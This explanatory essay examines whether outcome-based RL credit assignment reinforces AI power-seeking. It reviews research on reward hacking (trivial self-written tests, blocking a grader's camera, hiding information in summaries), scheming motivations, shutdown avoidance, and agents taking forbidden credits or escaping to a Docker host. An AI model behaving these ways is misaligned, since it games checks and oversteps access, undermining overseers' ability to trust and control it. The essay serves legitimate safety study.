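A diagram of how an action leads to reward helps identify which consequences to leave out of the credit. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In the running example, the path goes from requesting computing power, through having it, to finishing the task and earning the reward.

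Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting such a path during training. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action. The method resembles Pearl's direct effect but holds only the delicate part fixed.

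In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. If the person's position is treated as delicate, training scores the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so pushing them gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

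A developer could treat access to computing power the same way, with declining it as the default. Training would score the agent as if it had no extra computing power, so its expected reward would be 0.5 whether or not it took any. The advantage of taking it would fall to zero, like that of the status note. Training would stop reinforcing the acquisition but would not discourage it, so an agent that had picked up the tendency in pretraining might keep it.

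The main weakness is that an agent can change something without having an incentive to. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Also, when effects unfold over several steps, developers cannot learn from experiments alone what the reward would have been without the delicate path. They need a simulator or further assumptions.

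Some learning algorithms ignore certain consequences of an action without anyone having to specify which ones. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trained agents in a grid where a supervisor might stop them unless they first disabled an off-switch. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the agent will take its best available action next, even when the supervisor will stop it. Interruptions therefore don't lower the estimates, and the Q-learning agent left the switch alone. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the reward they actually earn, learned to disable it. Outcome-based policy-gradient training also uses the reward actually earned, so it would probably reinforce disabling the switch too, although Langlois and Everitt did not test this.

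In this case, accounting less accurately for the consequences of its actions made the agent easier to interrupt but also worse at protecting itself. In another grid, the Q-learning agent drank whisky that made many of its later actions random, while the agent trained with evolution strategies avoided it.

### Approval in place of later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", withholds credit for all later rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the environment are delicate. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high immediate reward plus expected future reward. MONA trains each step on this quantity instead:

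immediate reward + overseer's forecast of the action's future usefulness

The overseer may be a person or a model, and makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

Obtaining computing power earns no immediate reward, so under MONA its credit comes entirely from the overseer's forecast. If the overseer rates taking the computing power 0.2 higher than declining it, training reinforces taking it. Training discourages taking it if the overseer sees no good reason to and rates it lower, even though the agent would have succeeded more often with the extra power. MONA therefore still reinforces useful acquisitions that the overseer approves of.

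Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting control incentives. An ordinary agent choosing an action can have a control incentive over every later state and reward, because the action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and so on to each reward. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count for the action. The agent can have a control incentive over those two and over the state the action immediately produces, but not over later states, because they don't affect any reward that counts.

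The theorem describes what training rewards, which is not always what the agent does. An agent may have learned in pretraining to prepare exploits, or a step that looks good by itself may happen to set one up. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

According to another result in the paper, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward if the overseer's forecast always equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. MONA would then reinforce the same acquisitions as ordinary training, including any that exploit a flaw in the reward. So MONA helps only if the overseer judges whether an action serves the intended task, rather than predicting how much reward it will eventually bring.

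### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests and then the code to solve it. A separate model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length.

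Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary training credited the writing of the tests with the reward for the code as well as the tests' own score, while MONA credited it only with the tests' own score. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction affected what the model tried during training.

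Over ten random seeds per method, ordinary training earned more measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on high-quality tests that the agent had not seen. After about 500 training steps, one agent from ordinary training had to write code to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Agents tried such exploits under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

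The easy tests are an instrumental acquisition because they gave the agent influence over its own evaluation, which raised its later reward. More accurate credit assignment would have attributed that reward to the tests and reinforced them more reliably.

### Blocking the camera

The programming task had only two steps per episode, so it could not test intermediate horizons. Farquhar and colleagues tested these with Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. It can earn a second point by first blocking the camera with a box.

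The researchers derived the overseer's forecast from a policy that delivered one box as intended, then varied how many steps of later reward the agent's training took into account. The agent did not tamper with the camera when the horizon was one step, but learned to block it when the horizon was longer.

When the forecast had random errors, an agent trained with a very short horizon often failed at the task. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without tampering. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, training could use a longer horizon before tampering appeared. In practice, developers won't know how many steps an exploit takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

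The researchers also trained neural-network agents with PPO. Using the released data, Heath (2026) calculated in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent tampered in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and it learned to stop, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

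### When measured results replace the forecast

In a third experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries. The agent learned to hide forbidden information in the summaries under ordinary training but not under MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's forecast with a reward-based approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changed, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval for the summary. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the exploit returned. The agent learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of its summaries, which led the frozen model to make the decisions that earned reward.

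A short horizon is therefore not enough to stop useful acquisition from being reinforced if the credit for a step already includes its later results. In the running example, using a frozen agent's success rates as the approval would favour taking the computing power by 0.2, much as ordinary training does. An overseer could rate the acquisition low because it looked unjustified, but a measured success rate would not include that judgement.

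This distinguishes approval from the step-level credit in methods such as TWICE and GraphHCA, which calculate each step's score from episode outcomes and so reinforce any acquisition that leads to reward. Training each step only on such a score would give much finer credit than GRPO does, but would lose MONA's protection.

Approval can also depend partly on results, as when an overseer asks a prediction market how useful an action will be. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders might notice hidden information in a loan summary, expect it to earn reward and predict a high score without telling the overseer why. The overseer would then approve an exploit without understanding it. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to become less safe as it depends more on results, but their experiments compare only a few levels of dependence.

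### The price of relying on approval

An overseer who doesn't see why an action is useful won't approve of it, so MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would probably not have reinforced it. Similarly, an unusual acquisition that was harmless and very useful might never become common. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose exploits they thought developers could still detect and patch.

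MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Letting an agent explain its actions might help the overseer, but it would also let the agent win approval with a misleading explanation. The size of a step also matters, because if an agent can write one script that rents a server, uses it and delivers the result, the acquisition and the reward fall within the same step and withholding later rewards has no effect.

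Overseers cannot assess every step of a large training run by hand, so a model would probably have to provide many of the forecasts. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that estimated whether a step belonged to intended behaviour or to tampering. In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under the original forecast. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent may have avoided tampering only because it had not yet learned to do much. Most of Heath's settings also had only one run each.

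## Whether a reinforced acquisition becomes a general tendency

Credit assignment changes what an agent does in the situations it meets during training, but worries about power-seeking mostly concern other situations, such as a new kind of task or a job with wider access to a company's systems. Two agents that took the extra computing power equally often in training could behave quite differently in those situations, depending on what each had learned.

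An agent might have learned a narrow routine, such as requesting computing power at the start of one familiar kind of task. It might have learned a general heuristic of taking whatever resources it finds. Or it might have learned to pursue some goal, and to acquire things when it expects them to help. These accounts predict different behaviour in a new task:

| What the agent learned | Familiar resource that helps | Familiar resource that is useless | Unfamiliar resource that helps |
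|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow routine | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| General heuristic | Takes it | Takes it | Probably takes it |
| Goal with acquisition as a means | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |

### Surplus keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the clearest example of a useful acquisition turning into a general habit in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

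In the training mazes, every key could open another chest. Collecting keys was therefore useful for opening chests, and more accurate credit assignment would have reinforced it sooner. Collecting a surplus key deserves no credit, but the agent never encountered surplus keys in training, so no method of assigning credit could have taught it to leave them alone.

More varied training can teach agents to stop collecting a resource once it loses its use. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A collision destroys both the monster and the shield, so shields are useless once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples in long episodes than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes gave agents some experience without monsters, and they behaved almost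 exactly like the 200-step agents. Variation also helped in another game, where Langosco and colleagues always put a coin at the end of the level and the agent learned to run to the end whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A small share of such cases is not always enough to correct a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can come close to the best average reward if the situations that expose the mistake are rare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and these situations make up 1% of training, failing in all of them lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible reward may therefore stop at such a policy.

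More accurate credit could limit the spread of a useful acquisition to tasks where it doesn't help. Suppose that in 2% of training tasks the extra computing power doesn't help and lowers the reward by 0.05. The agent succeeds in half of these tasks either way and takes the computing power half the time, so taking it has an advantage of −0.025. To detect this by the two-standard-error criterion, trajectory-level credit needs about 1,600 episodes in which the agent takes the computing power in one of these tasks, or about 160,000 training episodes in total. A replay with shared luck would show the loss of 0.05 in the first comparison. An agent that can recognise these tasks would then learn much sooner not to take the computing power in them.

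Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training situations instead. An adversary looks for situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, because these tend to expose a wrong goal. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. Developers must also be able to create the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them.

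### What an update strengthens

Alex Turner, lead author of the theorem about optimal policies, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically become the agent's goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a blog post about what training selects for, repeats Turner's example of a robot that learns to pick up trash. Reward strengthens a circuit that moves the robot's arm when trash appears in the middle of its view. This circuit can control what the robot does even if the robot values neither reward nor a clean room.

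An agent might learn to request more machines whenever a job runs slowly, without having a wider interest in computing power. But the same request could also come from a general tendency to accept resources. If both the task-specific computation and the general tendency made the request more likely, even perfectly accurate credit for the request would strengthen both.

A simple policy shows how this could favour the general tendency. Suppose the log-odds of taking the computing power are the sum of two parameters, one shared by all tasks and one specific to each kind of task. All the parameters start at zero, so the agent initially takes the computing power half the time. Each update moves the shared parameter and the one for the current kind of task by the same amount. With ten equally common kinds of task, the shared parameter therefore moves ten times as far as any specific one. The table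 shows what the agent does once it takes the computing power in 95% of the familiar tasks where doing so helps.

| Training tasks | Chance of taking it in a new kind of task |
|---|---|
| One kind, where it helps | 81% |
| Ten kinds, where it always helps | 94% |
| Ten kinds: it helps in five and has no effect in five | 92% |
| Ten kinds: it helps in five and hurts equally in five | 50% |

When the computing power has no effect in half the tasks, the agent learns to take it 92% of the time in those tasks too. As with the needless web searches, correctly giving the acquisition zero credit does not counteract what the agent learned elsewhere. If the habit reduced reward even slightly, more accurate credit would correct it sooner. Real networks have far more overlapping features, so the percentages are only illustrative. But they suggest that training on a variety of tasks where acquisition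 always increases reward spreads the tendency, while including tasks where it reduces reward can contain it.

### Motivations that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls any computation that influences an AI's actions a "cognitive pattern". It uses two factors to predict which patterns will end up with influence. The first is how much the behaviour a pattern produces causes training to strengthen that pattern. The second, which the post calls "implicit priors", is everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

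A motivation, in the post's sense, is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. Three kinds could earn the maximum reward in a simple model of training:

- **Fitness-seekers** pursue reward, or something else that closely causes their own influence to grow.
- **Schemers** pursue a long-term goal that they can advance only if they keep their influence after training. They earn reward in order to reach deployment, the period when people put the AI to use.
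- **Optimal kludges** are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in programming tasks and pleasing a grader elsewhere, that together earn as much reward as possible.

Since all of these motivations could produce the same actions in training, even exact credit for those actions could not favor one over another. But it could change how much influence they have relative to motivations that earn less reward. According to the post, training will probably stop well short of the maximum reward, so the priors still matter. More accurate credit brings training closer to the maximum in the same number of episodes, so selection should matter more relative to the priors. If the reward doesn't depend on whether an agent respects a colleague's claim on a server, a motivation to respect that claim would lose influence sooner.

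The post also distinguishes two kinds of power-seeking. Gathering resources within a programming task can cause reward, so credit assignment can reinforce it directly, although a model would also need other motivations to earn the maximum reward. Long-term power results from keeping influence and brings no reward within the episode, so training can favour a schemer's interest in it only through the other things the schemer does to earn reward.

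A prior toward fewer parameters may favor a single general motivation over many narrow ones, while a prior toward less computation favors narrow routines. An agent can also come to pursue a means as an end if it never needs to check whether the means still serves its purpose. The post suggests that this could turn schemers into reward-seekers, and the same process might explain why the agent in the maze collected keys it couldn't use.

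According to the post, general motivations also gain an advantage whenever training introduces a task for which the agent has no routine. A developer with only a few kinds of reward might never create enough variety for this to matter. The post warns that its model may predict little if early accidents in training strongly affect what comes later. An agent that is caught and penalised a few times for an exploit might never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. In that case, the accuracy of the first few credit assignments could matter more than the average accuracy over a long run.

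### Goals that extend beyond training

Ngo and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that agents learn goals. They say a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how much existing networks do this, but expect it to become more common because planning makes good use of limited data.

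Such goals could apply much more widely than the tasks that produced them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was trained to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Ngo and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general representation of obedience. A goal without restrictions may also be simpler to represent than one limited to a particular language or number of steps. They compare this to the human desire for approval, which evolved in small groups but now leads some people to seek the approval of millions of strangers.

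Ngo and colleagues predict which goals an agent will learn by looking for those most consistently correlated with reward. How consistently acquiring resources correlates with success depends on the tasks. More accurate credit assignment cannot change that correlation, but it might make the agent more likely to learn a goal of acquiring resources and less likely to learn a goal of writing status notes.

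If the agent values resources only as a means to its goal, credit for past acquisitions matters less. An agent that plans well could work out that a server would help, even if training had never reinforced taking one. Exact credit might teach it sooner which resources are useful, but its behaviour in a new situation would depend mainly on its goal and its ability to plan.

### A choice about shutdown

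Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, work out what would follow if training did give an agent a goal. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were optimal. In the coin game, the set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. They assume the agent learns one goal from this set, with every goal equally likely.

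The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or do something else. Training never covered shutdown or any other state the agent can reach from this situation, so goals compatible with the training can assign any rewards to those states. One such goal might give a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0.3 for each visit to another state. If the expected number of visits is 2.5 after discounting, staying on earns 0.75, so the agent does better to shut down. Swapping the two rewards produces a goal that fits the training just as well, but with that goal staying on earns 2.5 and shutting down earns only 0.3.

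If the agent can reach n states that allow this swap, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states. A higher discount factor can raise the share because more states qualify when repeated visits are worth more.

The proof does not use credit assignment. More accurate credit may change what the agent does in training, and therefore which goals are compatible with its behaviour there. But the swaps involve only states that training never reached, so the same fraction applies.

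The proof applies only if the agent learns a goal, since otherwise there is no reward function to analyse. An agent with only narrow routines might or might not shut down, depending on how those routines carry over. The goals compatible with an agent's training are also probably not all equally likely. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. Most goals that fit its training would not have sent it there in a new maze, so this result would have been very unlikely if those goals had all been equally likely. Turner has similarly objected that if learning favours simple goals, counting all the possible ones gives little idea of what a real agent will do.

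Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that their simplifying assumptions are strong. Besides those about goals, they assume that no reward is negative and that the agent cannot return to any state it met in training. If rewards could be negative, staying on could lower the agent's total reward, and shutting down could prevent that. The theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, so it doesn't directly predict that an agent will accumulate servers or influence.

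### One model at successive stages of training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured how a language model's responses changed during outcome-based training. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025 to study whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The prompts cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned.

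Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. Its developers trained it first on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on preferences between pairs of responses, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

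| Checkpoint | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further rise to step 200 came from only six prompts, and the rates at the neighbouring checkpoints were lower, at 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak may be due to chance. The later fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing an instrumental response and three started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of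 the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% (13.2–32.9%), though Alparslan and colleagues tested only two of its checkpoints.

A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of responses on average, with 55.3% agreement at step 200 and 88.2% for the final model. Even the 88.2% is weak confirmation, because it equals the share of the final model's responses that GPT-4o considered harmless. The 75% agreement after supervised fine-tuning also equals the harmless share at that checkpoint. At both checkpoints, the average difference between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score. These matches would occur if Gemini had given every response a zero, in which case it did not independently detect any decline.

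Response length could also have affected the trend. Alparslan and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so if the later checkpoints produced longer reasoning, more of their responses may have ended before reaching a plan.

The benchmark measures what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it would do with real tools. None of its six categories is specifically about acquiring resources. Each model's checkpoints come from a single training sequence, so the study does not compare methods of assigning credit. The rewards depended on checkable answers, and Alparslan and colleagues note that mathematics and programming tasks give little direct incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If acquisition was never rewarded in training, the fall in instrumental responses cannot show what happens when it is.

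### Agents with something to acquire

Tests that give agents tools address the question more directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always fetched a key it needed to open a door. But objects that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour when they were useless. The paper suggests that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A language model may therefore tend to acquire things before reinforcement learning begins.

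In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models a total of 2,800 system administration tasks in an isolated Linux environment. They counted an action as power-seeking if the agent gained resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. After they corrected for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from 0% to 5.6% per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often began later tasks without instructions, and the researchers attribute some of its flagged behaviour to hallucination. Power-seeking was more common in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns (8.7%) than in those that took five or fewer (1.0%).

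These rates do not separate useful acquisitions from useless ones. Azarm and colleagues designed tasks in which power-seeking could help but was not strictly necessary, so a rarely needed backup could count as power-seeking, and so would a pointless request for access. They also told the judge to ignore unneeded administrator commands that were standard practice, so the rates could miss a common habit of acquiring access.

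*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied whether a shortcut was useful. Ten models each attempted seven workplace tasks, with eight versions of each task and three attempts at each version. The shortcuts included taking cloud credits from another team, using an account with more privileges and disabling shutdown controls. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases.

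In one pair of versions, agents were allowed to take the shortcut, and they took it in about 8.1% of attempts when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't. An agent with a general tendency to acquire whatever it could would have taken useless resources more often. When the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 attempts if the official route was open and 37 of 210 if it was blocked. Emphasising that success was critical didn't change the rate. In most of the cases the researchers confirmed from the logs, the agent had tried the official route first.

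This pattern fits agents that acquire things to finish the task, although a sufficiently detailed set of learned routines could also produce it. It differs from the behaviour of the agent that collected surplus keys. But the models were finished products with different training histories, so the comparison cannot show whether outcome-based training produced the pattern or whether more accurate credit would have changed it.

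## Which effect matters for the argument that trained AI will seek power

We can set out the argument that outcome-based training produces power-seeking AI as four premises:

1. In many training tasks, gaining resources, access, information or influence raises the odds of success.
2. Training on outcomes reinforces behaviour that raises the odds of success.
3. The reinforced behaviour generalises, so the agent tends to acquire such things in new situations too.
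4. This general tendency conflicts with people's ability to control the agent.

Ngo and colleagues supply most of this material, though they don't arrange it in these four steps.

### What accurate credit changes

More accurate credit assignment is directly relevant only to the premise that training reinforces whatever raises success. Whether acquiring resources helps depends on the tasks. If extra computing power raises success from 50% to 70%, it does so however the algorithm divides the credit. Whether the behaviour generalises depends mostly on the network and how varied its training was. Whether it conflicts with human control depends on what the agent can access and what people want from it.

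Accurate credit only modestly strengthens the premise that training reinforces useful resource acquisition, because ordinary training already reinforces acquisitions that are common and clearly useful. Exact credit mainly adds reinforcement for those that are rare or have small benefits.

Removing incidental habits leaves the argument's premises intact. Suppose an agent writes unnecessary status notes and repeats its searches, but also rents computing power when a task benefits from it. If more accurate credit assignment eliminated the notes and repeated searches, renting computing power would still help, so training would still reinforce it. The agent could then carry that behaviour over to tasks where it causes trouble.

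In a different argument, training reinforces useless acquisitions by accident, and these grow into a general tendency. Better credit assignment would weaken that argument, but chance does not reliably produce a tendency in one direction anyway. In the running example, with both probabilities near one half, each episode moves the parameter for the computing power by an average of +0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, both in units of the learning rate. The parameter for the note moves by zero on average, with almost the same standard deviation. The total average movement grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the typical random movement grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 episodes, the average movement towards the computing power is about twice the typical random movement. After 10,000, it is about 20 times as large, provided the updates are small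 enough to keep the probabilities near one half.

Not every useless habit comes from chance, but the needless web searches grew out of helpful ones, which exact credit would have reinforced too.

Finer credit could also affect what an agent comes to want. *Fitness-Seekers*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a "return-on-the-action seeker", which cares only about the later reward that training counts towards its current action. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, this agent behaves just like one that wants a high reward for the whole episode, but the two behave differently if training applies different standards to different actions. An agent that cares about one action at a time might be safer, since it could hardly take over anything with a single action, although Redwood Research puts little weight on this. Exact credit alone would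 not make the two agents behave differently, because every action's advantage is highest when the expected final reward is highest. Clipping might, because it limits the updates for individual actions.

### Why acquisition might help with almost any goal

The premise that acquisition helps comes from work on convergent instrumental goals. The best-known sources are Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, an agent does better if it stays switched on, whether its goal is to fetch coffee or make paperclips. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, both papers present the idea informally and contain little explicit discussion of power. These arguments concern agents that already have goals, so they don't show how often acquisition helps in the tasks that developers use for training.

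*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues, put the idea into mathematics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their definition of the power of a situation s as:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward the best policy could earn starting from s. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has a lot of power if it is in a good position to achieve many different goals.

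The theorems work by counting goals, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and can reach either fruit only by avoiding a ghost. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four, so staying alive is best for most of these goals.

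Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent's decision-making only has to be retargetable, not optimal. This means that changing some input, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every setting of that input that leads to a small set of outcomes has n rearrangements of its own that lead to a larger set. Then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. An agent that always does the same thing is not retargetable, because no setting changes its behaviour.

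Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword a few rooms away. The older algorithm DQN doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items can make its agent fetch the sword. With an algorithm that explores further, a developer can redirect the agent by making the sword worth more than the key. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power under most reward functions, but they say their results don't prove this about real systems.

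All of these theorems count possible goals or rewards, but developers choose particular tasks. Mathematics questions may offer nothing to acquire, while long business tasks may offer a great deal. Developers can measure whether a resource helps in their own training tasks by blocking it and comparing success rates. Access has also helped in individual cases. Ngo and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model found a mistake in the set-up of its programming environment that let it reach a Docker host, a machine that runs programs in isolated containers. The model found hidden information there and used it to complete the task in an unintended way.

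### Thorstad's objections and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doesn't deny that power would help with many goals, but argues that we can infer little from this about what AI systems will do. An agent can have several goals and refuse to sacrifice one for another. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare, so we have no reason to expect a bank robbery. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

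The four premises end with a conflict with human control, which is much weaker than catastrophe. An agent that keeps spare login details against its operators' wishes would count as such a conflict. All four premises could therefore hold even if Thorstad is right about catastrophe.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five objections to the theorems:

- Many of them establish something weaker than the pursuit of power over humanity, such as a tendency to avoid shutdown.
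- They treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.
- Some of the dangers they identify have simple technical fixes.
- They often leave out moral understanding and moral motivation.

The 2026 paper gives an example of a simple fix, in which designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either the danger has an easy solution, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what the agent will do.

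Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone might value helping an elderly stranger across the street at 1 and robbing the stranger at −100. We can swap the two numbers on paper, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber.

These objections seem strong against arguments that count possible goals. They are weaker against the premise that acquiring resources helps in training, because a developer can measure how much a resource helps without counting possible goals. If the resource helps, training will reinforce acquiring it, regardless of what an agent with different rewards would have done. Thorstad's case is more relevant to whether the behaviour generalises and how serious the resulting conflict would be.

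On generalisation, Thorstad points out that the agent that collected surplus keys was very simple. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, it rejected the idea as inefficient. Ngo and colleagues respond to a similar point by distinguishing what a model understands from what it pursues. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, along with features such as simplicity, and the model doesn't choose its goals, so it could understand its developers' wishes without adopting them. Thorstad is probably right that language models will rarely hoard things they know are useless, and the low rate of useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* supports this. But an agent that acquires only useful resources can still come into conflict with the people in charge.

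*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* answers Thorstad's 2024 paper more directly. It models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and always follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. The agent's utilities are random, with no outcome more likely than another to rank highly. In this setting, power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions of power. But we often can't rank the agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals, and in those cases we can't use the result to predict what it will do. The result is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore more reassuring about ordinary requests for a server than about very capable systems.

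Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* describes two opposing biases. If an early action leads to more choices later, more of the agent's possible plans begin with it, which favours that action. But those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow has no general answer about which bias is stronger. Turner has since agreed with a critic that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, but still considers the theorems informative about agents that plan with internal goals.

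### Useful acquisition, incidental habits or fresh planning

Several of these works can be used to argue that useful acquisition is the more important effect, though none compares it with incidental habits. Turner and Tadepalli's argument suggests that useful acquisition will grow as agents become more competent. For example, an agent gains nothing from renting a server it can't configure, but renting one becomes useful once it learns how, even though the task is the same. Redwood Research adds that training may favour widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more situations, and a tendency to gather resources could be such a pattern.

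Competence can also remove an agent's need for more resources. If an agent already succeeds 98% of the time, no resource can raise its success rate by more than 2 percentage points. Resource acquisition should therefore keep growing only if developers move on to harder tasks or reward something without a ceiling, such as profit. They have good reason to choose harder tasks, because outcomes provide no training signal in GRPO when every attempt at a task succeeds.

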